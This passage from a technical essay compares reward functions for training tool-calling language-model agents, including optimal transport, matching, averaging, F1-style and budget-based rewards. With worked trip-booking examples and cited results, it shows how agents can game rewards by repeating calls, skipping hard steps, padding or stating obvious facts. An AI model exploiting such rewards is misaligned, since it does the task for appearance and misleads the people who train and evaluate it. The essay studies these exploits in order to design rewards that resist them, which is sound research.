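where C is the cost, H(Z) is the entropy of the plan (highest when the plan spreads its weight evenly) and ε sets the strength of the smoothing. This makes the problem quick to solve and leaves only one best plan, so it removes the ties that trouble one-to-one matching. The five copies of call A earn 0.08 each, whereas without smoothing many ways of dividing the 0.4 would be equally good. An equal share isn't always a fair one, since a search that timed out would earn as much as the retry that worked.

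Strong smoothing also puts weight on the wrong targets. Making both calls earns 0.775 with ε = 0.1 but only 0.53 with ε = 1. The copying attempt earns 0.4 in both cases, so the extra reward for booking the hotel falls from 0.375 to 0.13.

### When copies still change the total

The total depends only on the proportions of the different calls. Five copies of call A have the same proportions as one, so they earn the same total. An agent that makes both calls twice earns 0.775, the same as one that makes each once. The total does change if the agent copies only some of the calls.

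| Calls | One-to-one matching | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A five times | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 1.55 | 0.775 |
| A four times and B | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| A, corrected A, B | 1.75 | 0.72 |
| A, corrected A, B twice | 1.75 | 0.83 |

Padding a complete attempt with three more flight searches lowers its total to 0.55, because call B's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/5. One-to-one matching needs a separate penalty for padding. But a genuine correction also lowers the total, from 0.775 to 0.72, even though it gets the traveller the right flight.

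After the correction, the agent can raise its total to 0.83 by booking the hotel a second time, which leaves the traveller with two rooms. The attempt then contains two flight searches and two bookings, matching the equal weights of the two targets. Copying an action can therefore raise the total under optimal transport. The possible gain is small, because no number of further copies could lift the total above 0.875, which is what the corrected search and one booking would earn without the mistaken search.

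Copies also do better in the turn-by-turn comparison, because sharing gives later copies some of the credit that the first would have kept. From turn 2 onwards, the attempt with five copies has a discounted return of 0.275, compared with 0.375 for a complete attempt. If the attempt that stopped counts as 0, the second copy of the flight search gets an advantage of +0.12, compared with −1 under one-to-one matching, and the hotel booking gets +0.77.

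### What the constraints contribute

Suppose a designer keeps the equal weights for calls but drops the limit on each target. Every call can then send all its weight to the target it resembles most, and the total is the average of the calls' best scores. Call A earns 0.8 whether the agent makes it once or five times, but calls A and B together earn 0.775, so the agent now earns more by skipping the hotel.

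The weights of the calls matter just as much. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) derives a reward that multiplies each step's share by the number of steps in the attempt. In practice, Fickinger and colleagues drop this factor because it is the same for every step of an attempt. But it differs between attempts of different lengths, and GRPO compares attempts. If the trip example kept the factor, calls A and B would earn 1.55 together, five copies of call A would earn 2.0 and nine copies would earn 3.6. The factor would penalize long attempts in the paper's setup, where rewards are negative costs, but with positive similarity scores it brings back the incentive to repeat calls.

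The rule can let calls leave some of their weight unused. If each target can receive up to 1 and each call can send up to 1, the best total always equals the total under one-to-one matching. Five copies of call A would then share 0.8, and correcting the search would raise the total again. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) lists the handling of unequal total weights among the field's open problems.

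### Shared credit against one-to-one matching

Qu and colleagues trained the same two models with both versions, and one-to-one matching beat shared credit on every benchmark for both. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.45 over the three benchmarks with shared credit and 36.07 with one-to-one matching. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 38.54 and 39.92. Shared credit still beat GRPO with only a final-answer reward by more than three points on each model.

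Qu and colleagues' explanation is that shared credit rewards near misses. A call with one wrong parameter can fail completely when it runs, yet it still earns part of the target's credit. They illustrate this by scoring one attempt both ways. The agent made six calls for five targets, including the failed castle search that scored 0.6 and the corrected search that scored 1.0.

| Call | One-to-one matching | Shared credit |
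|---|---|---|
| Failed castle search | 0 | 0.025 |
| Corrected castle search | 1.0 | 0.158 |
| Each of the other four calls | 1.0 | 0.167 |

These rewards are consistent with equal weights of 1/6 per call and 1/5 per target, and a smoothing strength of about 0.1. The failed search accounts for 0.042 of the castle target's weight and receives a reward of 0.6 times that amount. Only part of the corrected search's 0.167 weight can then go to that target, so it receives slightly less reward than the other correct calls.

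In the example, the rewards for the six calls add up to 5.0 under one-to-one matching but 0.85 under shared credit, while the correct final answer earns 1 in both cases. Relative to the answer, the calls therefore have about a sixth as much influence under shared credit as under one-to-one matching. This difference alone could explain the lower results, since Qu and colleagues found elsewhere that detailed rewards for calls improved their models.

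The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and one-to-one matching still gives credit for near misses. If an agent never corrects its flight search, a search with the wrong date still earns 0.8. A fairer test would scale both sets of rewards to the same total and compare them with and without credit for calls that fail. It would also count duplicates, which Qu and colleagues did not report for either version.

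The cost function also affects the results. On the FTRL tasks, the larger model scored 36.59 with the cost −S, 36.85 with a rescaled version and 35.28 with −eˢ. Qu and colleagues suggest that the exponential produces costs of very different sizes and makes the calculation unstable. But for scores between 0 and 1, eˢ only ranges from 1 to 2.72, so the reason for the drop is unclear. All three results are below the model's score of 39.28 with one-to-one matching.

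### Learning from a video

Robots that learn from demonstrations offer more evidence about which constraints matter. The targets are moments in an expert's performance, and the reward depends on how closely the robot's states resemble them. Dadashi and colleagues match steps to targets as the robot moves. Each target has a limited capacity, and each new step's weight goes to the nearest targets with capacity left. If the robot and the expert take the same number of steps, this amounts to one-to-one matching in which each step takes the closest remaining target. With this reward, a simulated humanoid learned to run from a single demonstration.

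Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, study tasks where order matters, such as picking up a stick and then pushing a bottle with it. The robot learns from one video, and each frame is a subgoal. The video may run faster or slower than the robot can move. A neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the frames are.

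Their first counterexample shows that optimal transport ignores order. An agent should visit the subgoals by going clockwise round a small grid, but it earns the same reward for going counter-clockwise and visiting them in reverse. Fu, Zhang and colleagues give a simpler case in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*. If the expert waits in one place and then moves to a second, an agent that moves to the second place at once and then comes back gets a perfect score, because it spends as much time in each place as the expert does.

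Dynamic time warping, an older method from speech recognition, matches the frames of two sequences in order. It pairs the first frame of one with the first frame of the other, does the same for the last frames, and never moves backwards in between. It then picks the pairing with the smallest total distance. Many frames of one sequence can share a frame of the other, so either sequence can run faster than the other.

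That freedom leads to the second counterexample. Huey and colleagues describe an agent that reaches the second subgoal and stops. Dynamic time warping enforces the order of the subgoals but doesn't limit how many frames can share credit for one. It therefore matches most of the agent's frames to the second subgoal without penalty, and the agent earns as much as one that completes the task.

The table below illustrates both problems in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. The demonstration has three subgoals, at cells 0, 2 and 4, and the agent takes one step at a time. The first agent finishes and stays at the end, the second waits at cell 2 and then takes one more step, and the third follows the first agent's path backwards. The first two numeric columns are costs, so lower is better, and the last is a reward.

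| Cells visited | Optimal transport | Dynamic time warping | Ordered coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 0.57 | 2 | 3.52 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.76 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.57 | 14 | 0.04 |

Dynamic time warping gives the agent that waits the same score as the first agent. Optimal transport penalizes waiting, because the subgoal at cell 2 can receive only a third of the total weight, but it gives the agent that goes backwards the same score as the first agent.

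### Covering the subgoals in order

The last column uses the reward that Huey and colleagues propose, called ordered coverage alignment (ORCA). It first turns the distance d between the agent's frame at time t and subgoal j into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the agent is at that subgoal:

Pₜⱼ = exp(−λ × d)

The temperature λ, which is 1 in the corridor example and in the experiments, sets how quickly the number falls with distance. ORCA then calculates the coverage Cₜⱼ, which estimates whether the agent has reached the first j subgoals in the right order by time t:

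Cₜⱼ = max(Cₜ₋₁,ⱼ, Cₜ,ⱼ₋₁ × Pₜⱼ)

For the first subgoal, coverage is the highest value of P so far. For each later subgoal j, the agent either keeps its earlier coverage or improves it by getting closer to j. Because of the multiplication, the agent can't get much coverage for a subgoal if it has missed the one before. The reward at time t is the coverage of all subgoals except the last, multiplied by the probability that the agent is at the last one now.

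In the corridor, the first two agents both have full coverage of the first two subgoals when they reach cell 2. Each then earns exp(−2) = 0.14 per step, because the last subgoal is two cells away. The first agent moves on, earning 0.37 at cell 3 and then 1 for each step at cell 4. The second keeps earning 0.14 per step while it waits at cell 2.

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark and four arm poses for a simulated humanoid. They also tested TemporalOT, a variant of optimal transport by Fu and colleagues that lets each of the agent's frames match only video frames from about the same time. A simple threshold rule gave credit for subgoals one at a time as the agent came close enough to each. In the table, the Meta-world figures are fractions of the expert's return, and the humanoid figures are the average number of successful steps out of 120.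 The misaligned videos kept the original speed for the first fifth and ran five to ten times faster after that.

| Reward | Meta-world, misaligned | Meta-world, aligned | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Threshold rule | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| TemporalOT, then ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

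ORCA clearly outperforms the other methods on the misaligned videos, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Huey and colleagues report improvements of 4.5 times on Meta-world and 6.6 times on the humanoid over TemporalOT, which they treat as the best frame-matching method. On the humanoid, however, plain optimal transport did better than TemporalOT, and ORCA with pretraining scored about three times as much as plain optimal transport. On the misaligned Meta-world tasks, ORCA scored about three times as much as the threshold rule.

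On the aligned videos, ORCA alone did worse than optimal transport. In the stick task, the arm went straight for the bottle without picking up the stick. It started close to the stick, so it already had partial coverage of the early subgoals without completing them and could earn more reward by hurrying to the later ones. Training with TemporalOT for the first half of the steps made the arm spend time on every subgoal, and its score on the aligned stick task rose from 0 to 0.48.

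### A limit, full coverage or an order

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tested a reward that scores each of the agent's states by its distance to the nearest expert state. Any number of states can match the same expert state, in any order, so an agent that never leaves the starting position can earn the maximum reward at every step. Agents that learned by trial and error with this reward had a success rate of zero on each of nine Meta-world tasks. On the same tasks, optimal transport averaged 43.5% and TemporalOT averaged 50.0%.

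Dong and colleagues conclude that the order of the states is essential in this setting, but their results are stronger evidence for the importance of the limit on each target. Plain optimal transport also ignores order, and it achieved most of the improvement. Order clearly helps, but how much is uncertain. On the same nine tasks, Fu and colleagues measured 61.1% for TemporalOT and at most 35.5% for plain optimal transport. TemporalOT also averages distances over neighbouring frames, so order may not explain the whole difference.

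The unlimited reward did much better when agents learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts. On one group of maze tasks, its total score was 403.9, compared with 385.2 for optimal transport. This is probably because an agent that learns only from recordings can't try new ways of collecting the reward. Dong and colleagues do not describe what the failed trial-and-error agents did, so it isn't certain that those agents stayed near the start.

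The aligned videos give similar evidence. Optimal transport, which limits how much weight each target can receive but ignores order, scored 0.47. Dynamic time warping, which enforces order without that limit, scored 0.21. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of requiring every target to be covered. When the weights on both sides are equal, the two are the same constraint, because weight that doesn't fit into one target has to go to another. The misaligned videos show the drawback of fixing the weights in advance. Equal weights push the agent to spend equal time on each frame of the video, regardless of how long it needs there.

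For repeated tool calls, the limit is the most important constraint. Full coverage reduces the reward for skipping the hotel, and an order is useful if a booking depends on an earlier search, but neither stops repetition by itself. ORCA requires both and still rewards the last subgoal at every step, because a robot should stay there once it has finished. If a designer used the trip example's similarity scores as the probabilities in ORCA, searching for the flight and then booking the hotel once would earn 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, while searching once and then booking the hotel eight times would earn 4.8.

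## Does dividing by the number of actions stop repetition?

Dividing the summed similarity scores by the number of actions stops the reward from growing with every copy. The average can't exceed the score of the agent's best call, however many copies the agent makes.

But an agent can still earn more by doing the task badly. In the trip example, the average gives the same rewards as optimal transport without a limit on each target, so the flight search alone (call A) earns 0.8, more than the 0.775 for the flight search and the hotel booking (call B) together. If the agent does book the hotel, it can raise its reward by repeating call A. Four copies of call A and one call B average 0.79, and more copies bring the average closer to 0.8.

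Omission and dilution can both raise the reward because an extra action raises an average only if it scores above that average. The hotel booking is useful and scores nearly as well as the flight search, but including it still lowers the reward. A plain average therefore discourages the agent from attempting the parts of a task that are hardest for it.

The differences in reward are small, but GRPO enlarges them. In the earlier group of four attempts, the two complete attempts now receive 0.775 each, while the attempt that stopped after the flight search and the one that repeated that search five times receive 0.8 each. GRPO therefore gives the complete attempts advantages of −1 and the other two +1, the reverse of the result under one-to-one matching.

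A reward for the final answer helps prevent omission. If only the complete attempts answer correctly, any final-answer reward above 0.025 makes them score higher than the incomplete ones. The reward doesn't stop dilution, because a padded attempt with a correct answer still earns 0.015 more than a correct attempt without padding. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts' scores differ only in their averages.

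Qu and colleagues trained comparison models with a reward of this type, taken from the FTRL project. They describe it as the number of successful tool calls divided by the number attempted. If the flight search works and the hotel booking fails, the ratio is 1/2. Stopping after the flight search would have earned 1, and adding three more successful flight searches would raise it from 1/2 to 4/5.

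On the FTRL tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with this ratio solved more sub-questions per tool call than the one trained with one-to-one matching (34.47 against 32.39), but a smaller share of the sub-questions overall (35.44% against 39.70%). A model that avoids risky calls would produce this pattern. But the 8-billion-parameter model did worse with the ratio on both measures, so the pattern may not be general. Both ratio-trained models still scored higher on average over the three benchmarks than models trained using GRPO with only a final-answer reward.

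### Averaging within each turn

An agent can make several calls in one turn, and *MatchTIR* averages the rewards of the calls within each turn. Qu and colleagues say they do this to make turns with different numbers of calls comparable and to discourage excessive tool use. The method then adds up the rewards of all the turns, so an agent can avoid the averaging by making its calls in separate turns.

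The table shows the rewards this rule gives in the trip example, first with raw similarity scores and then with one-to-one matching. Unmatched calls get 0, as in the main experiments.

| Calls | Raw scores, one turn | Raw scores, separate turns | Matched, one turn | Matched, separate turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.775 | 1.55 | 0.775 | 1.55 |
| A five times | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| A four times and B | 0.79 | 3.95 | 0.31 | 1.55 |

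With raw scores, five copies of call A would earn 0.8 in one turn but 4.0 across five turns. The matching step, not the averaging, removes this difference. Averaging penalizes duplicates that share a turn with a useful call, but a duplicate in a turn of its own incurs no penalty.

Averaging also gives honest agents less reward for making calls in parallel. The flight search and the hotel booking don't depend on each other, so a fast assistant would make both calls at once. It would earn 0.775 for them, half as much as an assistant that made them one after the other. Discounting doesn't remove the difference. If a correct final answer is worth 1 and rewards are discounted by 0.9 per turn, the return from turn 1 is 0.775 + 0.9 = 1.675 for the parallel attempt and 0.8 + 0.675 + 0.81 = 2.285 for the sequential attempt.

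This could teach an agent to work more slowly than it needs to, especially because some of the FTRL training tasks involve parallel steps. The published counts of tool calls are totals, so they don't show whether training had this effect. Since matching already limits the credit for each target, a designer could add up the matched rewards within a turn and give both assistants the same reward.

### A perfect score for an obvious fact

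Dilution is a known weakness of factual precision, a common measure of the accuracy of long texts. A language model breaks the text into small claims, and each claim is checked against a source such as Wikipedia. A claim scores 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not, and the text's score is the plain average over all claims.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is a human. Adding those ten sentences to a biography with six true claims out of ten raises its score from 60% to 80% (16/20). This matters for training because, as Jiang and colleagues note, researchers had already optimised models against automatic measures of this kind.

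Their remedy selects which claims to count before checking whether they are true. Each claim i has a weight wᵢ, and a program chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ = 1 if the program selects claim i and 0 if it does not

The program can't select two claims if one follows from the other. More than a chosen share of the selected claims must also be faithful to the original text, because the model that extracts the claims makes mistakes.

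The weights measure how informative a claim is. Jiang and colleagues start from statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A trained model estimates the claim's probability given each statement, and the weight is −log of the highest estimate. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 3. The program leaves out claims that follow directly from these starting statements.

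In the Biden example, the ten copies follow from one another, so the program could select at most one. It would also leave out that one because it is obvious, and the score would return to about 60%.

The weights also discourage guessing. Suppose a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails. Checking the two outcomes separately would give credit for one of them. But the program selects the combined claim, because it is less probable than expected from the probabilities of the two separate claims. The combined claim is false, so the text scores 0.

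To test the method, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned models to write bad texts. One version of each model stated obvious facts and another repeated easy ones. The table gives the texts' factual precision before and after the selection. The researchers checked the biographies with FActScore, a widely used measure based on Wikipedia, and the medical answers with SAFE, which uses web searches.

| Text | Biographies, all claims | Biographies, selected claims | Medical answers, all claims | Medical answers, selected claims |
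|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% | 39.5% | 0.1% |

Without the selection, the much weaker GPT-2 scored far higher on biographies by stating the obvious than Mistral did by writing normally. GPT-2 gained less from repetition, perhaps because a model has to produce a true fact about a person before it can repeat it. After the selection, Mistral's normal texts scored highest in both domains, although the selection also lowered the score of its normal medical answers by 12 points.

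In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the true claims in normal biographies false, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore. They never scored higher once the selection was applied.

These experiments show that the measure is easy to exploit, but the models learned the exploit from examples, so the experiments don't show how readily models would find it through reinforcement learning. The selection also doesn't penalize omissions. A biography with one true, informative sentence can still score 100%, because the method has no list of facts that the text should include. Some measures add a penalty for short texts, but a model can meet a length requirement without covering more of the subject. The method is also harder to apply to tool calls, because a repeated call can be a necessary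 retry, while a repeated fact adds nothing.

### Counting the missing targets

A denominator that includes the targets as well as the actions can penalise omission. With m actions, n targets and a matched total of M, the reward is

2M / (m + n)

This is a form of F1, with M / m as the precision and M / n as the recall. The table compares it with a plain average of the raw scores, the matched total divided by the number of actions, and the matched total divided by the larger of m and n. The last rule resembles the one Liu and colleagues use for image boxes.

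| Calls | Plain average | M / m | 2M / (m + n) | M / larger of m and n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.4 |
| A five times | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.229 | 0.16 |
| A four times and B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.443 | 0.31 |
| A, corrected A, B | 0.85 | 0.583 | 0.7 | 0.583 |

Matching removes the reward for dilution, but M / m still gives a higher reward for skipping the hotel. With either of the two denominators that also count targets, the honest attempt scores higher than omission, repetition or dilution. In the GRPO group, the F1-style reward gives each complete attempt an advantage of +0.88, the attempt that stopped −0.20 and the attempt with five copies −1.56. These are close to the advantages under one-to-one matching with a penalty of 0.2 for each unmatched call.

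Without the matching, the denominator doesn't stop repetition from raising the reward. If the formula used the raw total instead of M, two copies of call A would give a reward of 2 × 1.6 / 4 = 0.8, more than the 0.775 for honest behavior. Five copies would give 1.14, and the reward would approach 1.6 as the number of copies grew.

Like a penalty for unmatched calls, the F1-style reward can discourage corrections. An extra call raises the reward only if it adds more to M than half the current reward. After calls A and B, half the reward is 0.39, but correcting the flight date adds only 0.2 to M. The reward therefore falls from 0.775 to 0.7, even though the correction gets the traveller the right flight. If the first search had instead got all three values wrong, it would have scored 0.4, and correcting it would have raised the reward from 0.575 to 0.7.

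*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar F1 score to evaluate agents, but compares only tool names. The score counts repeated names, so if the reference has one flight search and one hotel booking, an agent that searches for flights five times would get 2 × 1 / (5 + 2) = 0.29. An agent that searches for the wrong flight and then books a hotel in the wrong city would get a perfect score, because its tool names match the reference.

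*Artemis* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that counts only the targets. It trains a vision-language model to list relevant objects before answering a question about an image. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the model's boxes with reference boxes. The object the question asks about has a weight of 0.8, and the other objects share the remaining 0.2. If the question is about a tiger and the image also contains an elephant, a zebra and a giraffe, a correct box around the tiger earns 0.8 and a correct box around each other animal earns 0.067.

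This part of the reward can't exceed 1, and copies don't raise it. But surplus boxes don't lower it either, since the weights depend only on the reference objects. Sun and colleagues report that the model tended to list a large number of candidates during training. They responded by accepting only boxes with an intersection over union of at least 0.8 and a closely matching label. Strict thresholds reduce the credit for poor guesses, but a failed guess still gets the same reward as no guess. A penalty on the length of the list, such as the one *VLM-R1* added to its detection reward, would give the model an incentive to leave out poor guesses.

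### When the agent makes too few calls

Pressure against extra actions can be too strong. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem in agents trained with a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Their reward model estimates whether a tool call is both necessary and well made. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version on 10,000 search attempts labelled by another language model.

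They compared two ways of turning the scores into advantages. The first, group-level estimation, pools the scores of all calls across all attempts at a prompt and applies the GRPO formula to them. Later calls usually score lower because earlier mistakes affect them, so they tend to fall below the pooled mean, and long attempts collect more negative advantages.

The trip example shows why this has the same effect as a plain average. Suppose two attempts search for flights (call A) and then book a hotel (call B), two others stop after the flight search, and the similarity scores serve as the model's scores. The pooled mean is 0.783. Every flight search gets +0.71 and every hotel booking gets −1.41, so training discourages the booking even though its score is good.

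The second method, turn-level estimation, compares first calls only with other first calls, second calls with other second calls, and so on. In the example, both hotel bookings now get 0. This removes the bias against them, but any incentive to book a hotel has to come from the final-answer reward.

Agents trained with group-level estimation averaged 2.36 calls per question on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 2.72 for agents trained with turn-level estimation. Their accuracy was 41.18, compared with 42.47 for the turn-level agents. Ma and colleagues describe the shorter attempts as reward hacking, but the 1.3-point difference in accuracy is modest and they don't report the spread between runs. Their caption for the call counts also names PPO, which doesn't compare groups of attempts, but in the text they discuss the counts as evidence about GRPO.

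The same work also shows the opposite failure. When the reward model judged only whether a search was well made, not whether it was necessary, the agents averaged 3.96 calls per question. The average was between 3.93 and 3.99 on all seven benchmarks, regardless of their difficulty. The agents had at most five turns, so they were probably searching in every turn except the last. Their average accuracy was 31.07, lower than with a model that judged only necessity (32.29). Judging both reduced the average to 2.75 calls per question.

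### A collapse to no calls at all

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It first examines 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools. A judging model found calls that could be deleted or merged in 183 of them. Of these, 116 contained repeated calls, and 68% of those 116 ended in a wrong answer. Repetition may not have caused the errors, since difficult questions could lead to both.

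OTC-PO is designed to reduce such waste by rewarding correct attempts for using few calls. It compares each attempt with the correct attempt in its group that used the fewest calls, so the standard becomes stricter as the agent makes fewer calls. If one attempt guesses the correct answer without any calls, the standard can fall to zero. When no attempt in a group makes a call, the group provides no evidence that a call would help.

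Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with their own implementation of OTC-PO. After step 300, it averaged 0.01 calls per attempt. It also stopped making calls in a longer run of 1,000 steps, and its success rate on the training tasks fell. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse, but they trained at a lower learning rate, so size may not explain the difference.

*CARE-PO* instead gives each task a fixed budget before training starts. A language model reduces a successful attempt to the steps that were needed, and their number becomes the budget. It also lists the evidence that those steps should find. The reward is

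V × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))]

V is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong answer, it is less than 1/3 of the share of the evidence found. The function tanh levels off at −1 and +1, which keeps the factor in brackets between 0.5 and 1.5. The setting γ controls how steeply the reward falls as the cost u rises, and

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of evidence missing

An exact repetition therefore counts twice. The table applies the formula to the trip example, with a budget of two calls, two pieces of evidence and γ = 1.

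| Attempt | Answer | Cost u | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| A, corrected A, B | Correct | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| A, exact retry of A, B | Correct | 2 | 0.62 |
| A four times and B | Correct | 4 | 0.50 |
| A only | Wrong | 1 | Below 0.17 |
| A five times | Wrong | 5 | Below 0.09 |
| No calls | Wrong | 1 | 0 |

A correct answer always earns more than 0.5, and a wrong answer always earns less, however many calls the agent makes. A correction or retry that turns a failure into a success therefore always increases the reward, which isn't guaranteed when a designer subtracts a fixed penalty for each unmatched call. The formula still penalizes a retry after a time-out too heavily, because it counts the retry as a repetition. Since the penalty levels off, an agent that has already made several wasted calls loses very little reward by making more.

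Ye and colleagues also add the successful example to each group of eight attempts. If most of the attempts fail, the example has a positive advantage and trains the model back towards using its tools. When the example scores below the group's mean, they set its advantage to zero so that the model doesn't learn to avoid it.

None of the three model sizes collapsed with this method. In the last fifth of training, 2.22% of the smallest model's attempts and 0.28% of the largest model's contained no calls. The table shows success rates on 165 GAIA questions, with the average number of calls in brackets. The low and high settings are prompt instructions for the same trained model to make fewer or more calls. For the largest model, the OTC-PO result comes from before the collapse.

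| Parameters | Untrained | OTC-PO | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% (8.27) | 28.1% (4.14) | 31.9% (5.01) | 31.9% (7.60) |
| 9 billion | 40.2% (8.26) | 40.6% (5.01) | 39.8% (3.42) | 43.8% (4.44) |
| 27 billion | 51.3% (10.66) | 52.1% (5.57) | 57.4% (5.20) | 54.7% (6.12) |

The judging model classified 58% of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model cut on the low setting as repeats, 20% as returning nothing new, and 21% as necessary. The harm from losing necessary calls was clearer on simpler questions that usually need two steps. On 2Wiki, one such benchmark, the model's success rate fell from 75.8% before training to 63.2% on the low setting and 70.4% on the high setting.

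The experiments don't show which part of the design prevented the collapse. Ye and colleagues removed the penalty for missing evidence in one test, but they used the 9-billion-parameter model, which hadn't collapsed even under OTC-PO. Its success rate barely changed, from 39.8% to 39.6%, while its calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00 per question. They did not report a run without the added example. Both the budget and the example require a successful attempt at every training task, so the method is no easier to apply than one-to-one matching when no solved example exists.

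## Can reward shaping pay for progress but not for repetition?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal. David Andre and Astro Teller had a similar problem with a soccer-playing robot. They rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

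*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses both cases. Both involve reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide the agent while it learns. Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards can never change the best policy.

### Why gains and losses cancel

Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign. An action that takes the agent from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

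F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, this is simply the change in potential. If a lap takes the bicycle 10 metres closer to the goal and then 10 metres away again, the original rule might pay 10 for the lap, but the potential rule pays 10 − 10 = 0.

The same cancellation works for any path. If an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

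[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and every later potential cancels in the same way until the last. The sum is therefore

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't favour one policy over another. The final potential can differ between policies, so its term has to vanish. In an endless task with γ below 1, the term shrinks towards 0 because the factor γᵀ does. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the end state to 0, so the shaping reward for the last action subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. In both cases, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and leaves their ranking unchanged.

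Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy optimal in some environments, so a designer who wants to use such a reward needs further assumptions about the environment.

### The best score so far as a potential

In the trip example, a natural potential is the best-score rule from earlier, which adds up the highest similarity reached so far for each target. The potential starts at 0 and is set back to 0 in the end state. The table shows an agent that makes the flight search (call A), repeats it, books the hotel (call B) and stops.

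| Action | Potential afterwards | Extra reward, γ = 1 | Extra reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Copy of call A | 0.8 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Call B | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.595 |
| End | 0 | −1.55 | −1.55 |

Without discounting, a copy earns nothing, and with γ = 0.9, a copy right after call A earns −0.08. A corrected flight search in the same position would still earn 0.2 without discounting and 0.1 with γ = 0.9.

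The small penalty for the copy depends on where the designer sets the potential's zero point. If the potential is minus the remaining distance to a perfect match, it starts at −2 and rises to −1.2 after call A. With γ = 0.9, a copy then earns 0.9 × (−1.2) + 1.2 = +0.12. The theorem still holds because later terms cancel this gain, but a training method that uses only the immediate reward would encourage the copy. Without discounting, the copy earns 0 under both versions.

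This potential depends on all the calls so far, so the state has to include them, as it does for any reward that counts each target only once. But once the state includes the history, the plain summed similarity reward is also a change in potential, where the potential is the raw total so far. Five copies of call A still raise that total by 0.8 each, so cancellation along a path doesn't by itself prevent reward for repetition. The designer also needs either a potential that a copy can't raise or an end state where the accumulated potential is subtracted.

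### Taking the final potential back or keeping it

If training subtracts the final potential at the end of each attempt, the extra rewards in every attempt at the trip task add up to 0, whether the agent made both calls, skipped the hotel or searched for flights nine times. The attempts' total rewards then differ only in the reward for the final answer. This follows from the theorem, and it means that shaping doesn't change the advantages GRPO computes by comparing whole attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are still 0.

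Shaping can still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers algorithms that store an estimate of the return for each action in each state. It shows that adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as leaving them out and starting the estimates at the potentials. A good potential therefore acts as a good initial estimate, which the agent corrects with experience.

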